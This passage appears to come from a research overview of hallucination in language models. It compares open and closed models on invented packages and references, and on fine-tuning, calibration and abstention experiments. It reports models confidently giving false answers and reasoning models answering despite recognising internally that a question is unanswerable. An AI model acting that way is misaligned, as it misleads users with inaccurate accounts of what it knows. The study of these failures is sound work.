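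In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Daily testing is well suited to finding such cases. If a chatbot has a 99% chance of answering a question correctly on any given day, independently of other days, it has about an even chance of being wrong at least once over 70 days. At 90%, it would be wrong on about seven of those days, but a journalist who asked only once would most likely see no error.

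A change in an answer from Sunday to Monday is limited evidence of what caused it. Models generate text partly at random, so an answer can change when nothing else has. It can also change because the search returned different pages or the company replaced the model. Repeating the question several times on each day would help separate random variation from a real change, since only a real change would shift most of the answers at once.

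Outdated information caused more obvious problems in a test of voting advice before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, put real voters' questions to seven products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarizes NPR's report on the results, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics in October were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

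The researchers found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The other four products (Perplexity and three from Google) were wrong about 7% of the time on average, assuming all seven products answered the same number of questions. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

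Claude's poor result seems inconsistent with AA-Omniscience, where Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy. The voters' questions may have gone to a different Claude model. But even the same model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Registration deadlines vary by place and change between elections, so a product gets them right mainly by finding the current official page. AA-Omniscience gives the model no search tool, so it doesn't test this.

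### Which part of the product failed

It is hard to tell from a product's wrong answer what caused the error. In *Can you trust AI?*, from the British consumer organization Which?, Laughlin describes asking ChatGPT how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free savings account. The real allowance was £20,000. ChatGPT did not correct the figure, and gave advice that could have led the user to break the tax rules. The model may not have learned the limit, or it may have learned it and used the user's figure anyway. The product may also have failed to search, or searched and found an old page.

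A tester can narrow down the cause of a wrong answer by giving the underlying model the correct official page through an API and asking again. A right answer would suggest that the app's search caused the error, while a wrong one would suggest that the model misread the page. The result is only suggestive, because the app may add hidden instructions or run a different version of the model from the API.

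Which? asked six AI tools 40 consumer questions and found that Google's Gemini performed differently from its AI Overviews, the summaries in Google Search. An error rate for one of a company's products may therefore not apply to its others. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that answers can also vary with system updates and with the user's subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations, so two people who ask the same app the same question on the same day may get different results.

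Researchers usually test open-weight models without a search engine or a company's hidden instructions, so a gap between such a test and a product study may not reflect any difference in the weights. Search alone removed well over half of Claude Opus 4.5's errors on HalluHard's research questions. A fair comparison would give both models the same search tool. Product studies are still the better evidence of what users get, particularly on current events and local rules, which most of the recall benchmarks avoid because the right answers keep changing.

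### Invented cases and references

Some errors become public without anyone running a test. In 2023, a federal court in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, has since built a public database of court decisions from many countries that deal with AI-invented material, most often fake citations. Invented references have also appeared in published research.

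These records are strong evidence that false citations get past people with a professional duty to check them. They can't be used to calculate a hallucination rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with a chatbot and got right. A case enters Charlotin's database only if someone uses a chatbot for a filing, the chatbot invents a citation, the person fails to remove it, and a court notices and writes about it, so the total depends on all of these steps.

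The number of court decisions that mention invented cases can rise even as models improve. Suppose lawyers use chatbots for 100,000 filings in one year, and 2% of the drafts contain an invented case. The lawyers miss half of these, and judges point out a tenth of the missed ones in written decisions, which adds 100 decisions to the record. The next year, lawyers use chatbots for 400,000 filings, and a better model invents cases in only 1% of drafts. The lawyers still miss half, but judges are more alert and point out a fifth of those. That adds 400 decisions, four times as many, although the model's error rate has halved. The count could also fall while models got worse, if lawyers checked more carefully.

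Even a reliable product can produce many errors when enough people use it. Google says AI Overviews has 2.5 billion users a month, a figure cited in Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. If each of them read one summary a month and one summary in a thousand was seriously wrong, 2.5 million people a month would see a serious error.

Published papers allow a slightly better measure than court decisions, because anyone can count the references in a journal and look each one up. This gives the share of published references that don't exist, which is not a model's error rate, because authors also write many references by hand, delete some invented ones before submission, and copy others from earlier papers. A failed lookup also doesn't prove that a reference was invented, since people misspell titles and indexes have gaps. Only a controlled audit, which asks models for a known number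 of references, provides the right denominator for calculating an error rate.

Looking up references may also miss a growing part of the problem. The HalluHard results showed that web search prevents invented references much better than it prevents false descriptions of real ones. A paper written with a chatbot that searches the web could list only real titles, and a reader would find the errors only by opening the sources.

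## Open and closed models given the same tasks

Researchers can avoid much of the confusion in product tests by giving open and closed models identical prompts and grading the replies the same way. In tests of this kind in 2026, the two groups invented software packages and references at similar rates, although most of the closed models were not their developers' largest. Which model does best still depends heavily on the task. Both groups make more errors on facts that are rare in training text, and they invent some of the same things.

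### Invented software packages

Code written by a model often names packages, which are ready-made software that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Sometimes the model names a package that does not exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can register that name and upload malware under it.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) repeated a study in which Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. By Churilov's account, the original study collected 576,000 code samples. The commercial models invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they named, compared with 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

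That fourfold gap did not appear in every test from the period. When Ravichander and colleagues gave 14 models Python questions based on posts from the programming forum Stack Overflow, no model invented more than 7% of its packages on average. The small open-weight model Mistral 7B invented 2%, compared with 4% for GPT-4. Easier questions may partly explain this, since the models Churilov tested also invented fewer packages on Stack Overflow questions than on questions written by a language model.

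In April 2026, Churilov gave the original study's prompts to four closed models and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, and collected 199,840 replies. For earlier versions of the paper, Churilov checked the package names against lists from 2025, which lacked newer packages. For the November 2026 version, Churilov queried the live registries instead, looking up each name in two ways, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all four lookups failed to find it.

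The check also compares dates, so a name that nobody had registered when the model produced it counts as invented even if someone registered it later. Churilov also stopped counting correct Python import statements where the module and package names differ. Together, the corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

The last column of the table was calculated from the two columns that cover all replies.

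| Model | Weights | Refusals | Invented share of packages named | Share of all replies with an invented package | Same share, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 1.3% | 3.63% | 2.34% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 18.8% | 4.09% | 2.75% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 8.1% | 4.77% | 3.39% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | open | 2.0% | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.7% |
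| GPT-5.4-mini | closed | 31.5% | 5.02% | 2.15% | 3.1% |

DeepSeek's 4.80% is statistically indistinguishable from the rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, and its rank depends on how refusals are counted. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest share of invented packages but the lowest share of replies containing one, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. With refusals excluded, GPT-5.4-mini drops to third and DeepSeek rises to second. Churilov ran GPT-5.4-mini at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so its refusals and errors may differ at other settings.

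Closed models have shown little sign of improvement since 2024. Their rates are now 3.6% to 5.0%, down from 5.2%, but the corrections account for much of the apparent drop. Under the older method, which is closer to the one Spracklen and colleagues used, the 2026 models scored between 4.6% and 6.1%. DeepSeek was within the closed models' range under both methods, so the corrections do not explain its parity with them.

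Results from one strong open-weight model don't show that open models in general have caught up. Churilov warns that smaller or older ones may still hallucinate packages at rates like those of 2024, and newer evidence supports this. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, at least two of which have 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Across the eight, 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48% of the packages it named.

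The parity is also untested for some closed models, since Churilov included no Claude Opus model and no full-size GPT-5.4. DeepSeek's API does not fix the model version, and its responses around that time named a newer model, so the DeepSeek figure may not come entirely from V3.2. The prompts had been public since January 2025, so any of the five models could have been trained on them.

### Invented references

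In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked five open and five closed models for scholarly references on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models returned 69,557 references. A program searched for each one in three scholarly databases and scored the best match from 0 to 100, based on title, authors and year. In the main results, Naser counts any reference scoring below 80 as invented. A looser standard also accepts scores from 65 to 79.

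| Model | Weights | References | Invented, strict standard | Invented, looser standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | closed | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | closed | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | open | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | closed | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
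| Mistral Small 3 | open | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | closed | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | open | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Naser reports average rates of 41.3% for the open models and 42.3% for the closed ones. These averages pool all the references, so models that listed more references carry more weight. If each model counts equally, the open models average 41.5% and the closed ones 37.1%, which reverses the order. Both differences are small compared with the range within each group. The closed models include both the best and the worst of the ten.

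The strict standard probably overstates how often models invent references. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it classified 71 as real. Counting all references in that range as real lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the rates for open models (16.9%) and closed models (18.0%) are still close.

The paper's totals also seem inconsistent. Models invented 74.1% of references when asked for recent work and 55.0% when asked for seminal work, so an overall rate of 41.7% is impossible if it covers only those two kinds of request. The total probably also includes a third kind, described in the appendix, in which the model picks five papers from a supplied list. If so, the published rates for each model include references copied from a list, and therefore understate how often the models invent references from memory.

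This mixture may also make the two GPT-5 models look better than they are. Each returned fewer than half as many references as the other models did on average. If they returned fewer references mainly when asked to answer from memory, copied references would make up an unusually large share of their totals.

The similar averages do not mean that open models match the best closed ones, because Naser deliberately left out the largest closed models and those that specialize in reasoning. All five closed models are small members of their families, while the open group includes large models such as DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2.5.

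In HalluHard, which did include closed flagships, open-weight models also hallucinated about as often as small closed ones. Fan and colleagues found that the gap between open-weight models and the flagships varied by subject. In coding without search, the best open-weight model had a hallucination rate of 59.2%, compared with 25.7% for Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was much smaller on research questions, where the best open-weight model had a rate of 88.6%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

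### Why closed models led in 2024

Early comparisons were usually between large commercial models and small open ones. In *The Dawn After the Dark*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) put 8,770 questions to five closed models and six open-weight models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In biomedicine, 15% of ChatGPT's answers contained a false statement, compared with 51% to 61% for the open-weight models.

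Not every closed model had that lead. OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 made errors in 71% of its answers to general-knowledge questions, a higher rate than four of the six open-weight models. Claude 2 had the lowest rate on those questions, at 39%, but only because it refused to answer most of them.

The choice of judge could also have favored ChatGPT, because Li and colleagues used GPT-4, from the same developer, to decide which statements were false. GPT-4's judgments matched human judgments on more than 90% of statements, but Li and colleagues checked this only on ChatGPT's answers. However, they had selected questions that ChatGPT answered inconsistently, which should have counted against it.

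Ravichander and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed 12 open models overall. Their lead was largest on tasks that relied on facts stored in the model. In biographies, 13% of GPT-4's claims were false, compared with 33% for the best open model. In summaries, where the source text contained the facts, the open-weight Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 both had a 2% error rate. This suggests that the closed models' advantage came from storing more facts, which usually requires a larger model and more training data. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

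### One developer, both kinds of model

Two models from the same developer and period are likely to have more in common than two from rival companies. OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company post-trained them with reinforcement learning methods similar to those it used for the closed model o3. It compared them with the closed o4-mini on SimpleQA and PersonQA, without web access. The abstention figures in the table are what is left after subtracting correct and incorrect answers from the total.

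| Test | Model | Weights | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-20b | open | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| SimpleQA | gpt-oss-120b | open | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | closed | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-20b | open | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| PersonQA | gpt-oss-120b | open | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | closed | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |

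OpenAI attributes the gap to size, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. The two open models fit this explanation, since the larger one gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones on both tests. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of o4-mini, so the explanation is harder to confirm for that model. Training text could also matter. OpenAI trained the open models with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which may have left out many of the obscure facts in SimpleQA.

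Size cannot explain why other closed models from the same month made far fewer errors. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-nano answered only 11% of questions correctly, fewer than gpt-oss-120b, but it answered 31% incorrectly, compared with 78% for gpt-oss-120b. It abstained on more than half of the questions, probably because of its post-training or instructions in the prompt. Using gpt-oss-120b to estimate the wrong-answer rate of OpenAI's new small closed models would have given a figure that was far too high, even though the same company made them all.

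The same model's share of wrong answers differed from o4-mini's by three points on SimpleQA and by 13 points on PersonQA. So even when two models are closely related, the open-weight one can predict the closed one's error level well on one test and poorly on another.

Google also develops both open-weight models (Gemma) and closed ones (Gemini). A fair comparison between them would have to match release dates as well as sizes, because Gemini changes quickly, as Google DeepMind's results for successive versions show.

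### Which rankings hold

Model rankings do not carry over well between these tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented packages among Churilov's five models and, under the strict standard, the highest rate of invented references among Naser's ten. DeepSeek's models did worse than Haiku on packages and much better on references. Whether the open or the closed model does better can therefore depend on the task.

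A model's size relative to others in its family is a better guide to how often it hallucinates. Among open models, Llama 4 Maverick invented fewer references than the smaller Llama 4 Scout, and among closed models, GPT-5-mini invented fewer than the smaller GPT-5-nano, under both the strict and the looser standard. There are exceptions, such as Haiku 4.5, which invented fewer packages than the larger Sonnet 4.6. Ravichander and colleagues also found that larger models did no better on questions a model should decline, such as requests to describe a meeting between two people who never lived at the same time.

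Newer models are not always more reliable than older ones. Under the strict standard, the share of invented references fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. An old open model may therefore do better or worse than a new closed one, depending on the developer and the task.

### Effects that run in the same direction

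All ten models Naser tested invented a larger share of references when asked for recent work than for seminal work. The gap ranged from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Llama 4 Scout. Naser suggests that seminal papers appear often in training text, while recent ones may appear only a few times or not at all. This matches the theoretical prediction that models should make more errors on rare facts, whether or not their weights are public.

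Li and colleagues had found a similar effect in older models. They asked ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2-Chat 7B to introduce 1,000 subjects from Wikipedia, and sorted the subjects into ten groups by how often Wikipedia mentions them. Both models had their lowest hallucination rates on the most frequently mentioned group.

Churilov's results were also consistent across models. All five invented a larger share of packages in Python than in JavaScript, and a larger share when a language model had written the questions than when they came from Stack Overflow. But in 2024, Spracklen and colleagues had found a higher rate in JavaScript than in Python. An effect can therefore hold across open and closed models of one generation and reverse in the next, so the age of a finding matters as much as the type of model it came from.

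Changes to the prompt give more mixed results. Li and colleagues found that adding worked examples written by ChatGPT reduced the share of general-knowledge answers containing an error from 60% to 29% for ChatGPT and from 77% to 54% for Llama 2-Chat. But the share of false statements within ChatGPT's answers hardly changed, so shorter answers may explain much of its improvement.

Smaller effects sometimes went in opposite directions in open and closed models. On finance questions, a more detailed task description lowered ChatGPT's share of answers with an error from 47% to 39%, but raised Llama 2-Chat's from 69% to 74%. With only about 200 questions per subject, differences of this size could be due to chance. On HalluHard, more reasoning also moved abstention rates in opposite directions for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Findings about rare facts are therefore safer to apply from open models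 to closed ones than findings about prompts or reasoning settings.

### The same invented names and wrong answers

Open and closed models also share specific errors. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. These are less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct names the models invented, but they account for about 42% of the times a model used an invented name (2,699 of 6,363).

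The overlap in invented names does not depend on whether the models are open or closed. The most similar lists came from DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, and GPT-5.4-mini, a closed one, which shared 34% of the names that either invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two closed models from the same developer, shared only 18%.

Shared training text is one likely cause. Tutorials may refer to a package by an informal name, and several developers may train their models on the same tutorials. Ravichander and colleagues found between 38% and 72% of the open models' invented package names in public text collections. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data are secret, they searched a public collection of web pages as a substitute and found 42% and 52% of the invented names, respectively. Some of the names belonged to private parts of a project, and others to functions inside a real package.

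Models may also follow the same naming patterns independently. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package name by one character. Churilov could not tell these causes apart.

A shared name is more valuable to an attacker than one that a single model invents, because one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, and at least one of the new packages contained malware.

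Shared errors are also common outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 open and closed models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that would seem plausible to anyone, or from mistakes in the answer key.

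More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a developer had a smaller effect than accuracy. As open models become more accurate, they may therefore share more of the closed models' errors.

Shared errors also distort comparisons that use a judge model. Kim and colleagues found that models serving as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that they would also have given. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own developer. A test with a closed judge could therefore favor smaller models from the same developer over open ones.

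Researchers sometimes hope to avoid shared errors by pairing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may help less than expected. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

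If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 9.8%, and lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it only to 8.2%. Making both models more accurate would help more. If each accepted 10% of false claims, the shared rate would be 4.2% even at a correlation of 0.36.

Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations of this size in 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. They tested no closed models, but the formula applies to any pair, so being trained by a different company does not by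 itself make a closed model an independent check on an open one.

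## Experiments on how fine-tuning changes factual errors

Comparing finished models rarely shows what causes their errors. Researchers can learn more by changing part of one model's post-training and testing it again. They have done this mostly with open-weight models, many with fewer than 15 billion parameters, but one of the most influential experiments used a closed model from Google.

### Teaching a model new facts

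Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. Some of those answers contain facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of such facts in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* by fine-tuning PaLM 2-S, a closed model that Google had pretrained but not post-trained. As an intern at Google at the time, Gekhman had access that outsiders lack.

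The team first estimated which short questions, such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?", the model could already answer correctly. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples and, for each set, recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at random.

| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | always right | any | 24% |
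| Maybe known | sometimes right | any | 23% |
| Weakly known | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on questions outside those sets. The models could answer these questions only with facts learned in pretraining, so a drop in accuracy meant that the models were getting those facts wrong.

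PaLM 2-S learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. It could already produce the answer to a known question, so training only had to make that answer more likely. An unknown fact about an obscure place can't be inferred from facts about other places, so the model probably had to store each one separately. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones.

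Accuracy fell as the model went on to learn the unknown facts. With a training set of half known and half unknown facts, it dropped from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on highly known facts fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. A simple formula fits the results across all the training sets fairly well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*

Here *K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. If the model learns a training set of only unknown facts, the formula predicts 28.6% accuracy, while the measured accuracy was 25.8%.

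Removing the unknown facts from the training data barely changed peak accuracy but prevented most of the later decline. The damage therefore requires both unknown facts and enough training for the model to learn them. A developer can avoid it by filtering out those facts or by stopping training early, although one stopping point may not suit every task in a large training mixture.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on three open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Gekhman worked on both studies, so the replication is not fully independent. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy on highly known facts rose to 93% as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy stayed high when the training data contained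 no new facts. The other two models showed the same pattern.

The decline was smaller on more realistic data. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and replies, accuracy on old facts fell 7.4 points from its peak, ending 2.6 points below where it had started. The damage measured with one training set can therefore differ greatly from the damage caused by another, even on the same model.

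### Why old facts suffer

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer without knowledge. Consistent with this, they found that learning unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, also lowered the model's accuracy on other kinds, such as who founded a company.

Kaplan and colleagues tested that explanation against two others: that new facts use up the model's limited storage, or that they interfere with old facts the model represents similarly. They taught the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model invented facts about places, some with realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others with codes such as "Loc_fcfb42". Realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while codes caused almost none, even with a million new facts. This supports interference, because names and codes would have done similar damage if the cause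 had been answering without knowledge or running out of storage.

This is good evidence that interference causes the loss of old facts in that model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a compatible result, in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts. The habit explanation may still hold for questions a model could never answer. Gekhman and colleagues cite work by Kang and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions the way their training examples responded to unfamiliar facts. A model whose examples gave confident answers to such facts therefore answers unfamiliar questions confidently too.

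To reduce interference, Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalized later versions for drifting from the copy's predictions. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. When they instead updated only the attention layers, which move information between words, the model kept its old facts but learned only 1% of the new ones.

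### Training on what the model knows

If fine-tuning on facts a model doesn't know causes errors, removing those facts from the training answers should reduce errors. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested this on the open-weight Qwen 3 4B in *Stick to What You Know*. They split each training answer into separate claims and asked the model about each one in several ways before fine-tuning. They counted a claim as known if the model could recall it consistently. They then fine-tuned three versions of the model on the same prompts, with the same number of refusals, and varied only which claims they kept. Each version wrote biographies of 500 people, which a program checked against Wikipedia. The counts of unsupported claims are calculated from the published figures.

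| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | about 2,500 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | about 6,500 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | about 5,700 | 39.1% |

The version trained on known claims alone made less than half as many unsupported claims as either of the others, largely because it declined to write about 43% of the people. The training data for all three versions included 302 refusals, but the models apparently learned to refuse when given unfamiliar people only if the other training answers were limited to known claims.

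Raising the share of known claims in the training answers from none to half made almost no difference, unlike the linear effect in PaLM 2-S. Filtering out only some unknown claims may therefore achieve little for long answers, but one small model is weak evidence for a general rule. The training answers with no known claims also contained fewer claims on average, a difference Becker and colleagues could not control.

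For unknown facts, a developer can change the training answer to "I don't know" instead of removing the question. Gekhman and colleagues did this with PaLM 2-S, using the training set with half known and half unknown facts. The shares of all test questions are calculated from their results.

| Label on unknown training facts | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | to the peak | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
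| "I don't know" | to the peak | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| True answer | 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

At the peak, the new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by about 7 points. The net score rose from −14 to 14. This is one of the few training experiments of this kind on a closed model, and it shows that fine-tuning can reduce hallucinations as well as increase them.

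### Preference training and confidence

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model on preferences between pairs of replies. The main evidence of how this affects a closed model is the loss of calibration reported in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before post-training, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice options closely matched how often those options were correct, but they matched much less well afterwards.

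OpenAI also credits post-training with improving GPT-4's results on measures of factuality. Post-training can reduce errors and still worsen calibration. A model that is right 50% of the time and gives its answers a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated. If post-training makes it right 70% of the time but raises the probability to 95%, it makes fewer errors but is worse calibrated. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4.

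One suspected cause of overconfidence is the reward model, which is trained to predict which replies people prefer and scores new replies during reinforcement learning. If people prefer confident replies, the reward model can give them higher scores even when they are wrong. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compares ordinary reinforcement learning with two versions that recalibrate the reward, on models including the open-weight Mistral-7B.

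Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a reward model. It trains directly on pairs of replies by minimizing

loss = log(1 + e^(−*m*))

where *m*, the margin, measures how much more strongly the model favors the preferred reply over the rejected one than it did before DPO. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. It never reaches zero, so the training always rewards a wider margin, even if the model had good reason to be unsure. In a comparison of four methods, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the worst calibration with DPO and the best with a form of fine-tuning designed to restore it.

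In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open-weight models before and after post-training on 22,267 factual questions. They counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the originals. The increase is more reliable than its size, because the paper's tables are inconsistent. They give 97, 63 and 186 confident errors for Mistral-7B before post-training, and they conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered that model's accuracy.

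Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changes in the weights rather than to the chat format that post-trained models use, but their figures only partly support this. Llama 3 8B went from 18 confident errors to 637 with the chat format but only to 108 without it, so removing the format eliminated about 85% of the increase. That share was about two thirds for Qwen3 8B and half for Mistral-7B. People who use a closed model through an app always get both the post-trained weights and the product's chat format, so they would experience the combined effect.

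Huang and colleagues tested the role of the margin by training Mistral-7B with a version of DPO that caps it according to how uncertain the model is. After several passes through the data, this version made up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard DPO, without losing performance on general reasoning tests. This supports the idea that unlimited margins cause some of the overconfidence. It also means that the developer of a closed model could use preference training without causing as much overconfidence as standard DPO does.

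### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. If every problem has an answer, a model is never rewarded for saying "I don't know." In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of this training on how often four open-weight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters decline to answer. Three were from the Qwen 2.5 family and one was a Llama 3.1 model.

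The researchers trained the models on about 40,000 competition math problems and then tested them on questions with no answer. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know. All four models abstained less often after the training. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it. A model that fails to abstain typically invents the missing quantity and solves the problem as if the question had supplied it.

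Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini created by deleting a key condition or making it ambiguous. They also changed the reward so that "I don't know" earned a point on those problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems instead of 8%. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on ordinary school math and from 57% to 50% on a harder competition set. The smallest model barely changed until at least 30% of its training problems were unanswerable.

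The same model also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although it had trained only on math. But all the answerable questions in the evaluation were about math, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored even higher. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge is therefore premature.

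*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of questions, including ones that a model should answer. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out information, such as a question that gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much a dog needs, but omits the dog's weight. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. Llama 3.1 8B judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

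To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two open-weight reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 from Qwen 2.5 32B. On average, the reasoning versions abstained 24% less often when they should have, even on math and science questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and made it worse on one dataset. Both models learned largely by imitating written reasoning, so these results do not show that reinforcement learning caused the drop in abstention.

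The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models could internally recognize that a problem was unsolvable and still fail to abstain.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested three closed models, all now superseded. GPT-4o tied with the open-weight Qwen 2.5 32B for the best average score. It also beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on most of the benchmark, though not on some questions with false premises. The difference is in the same direction as in the open models, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-4o and o1 were trained from the same starting model. When o1 reasoned for longer, the results were mixed.

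### Which stage changes what

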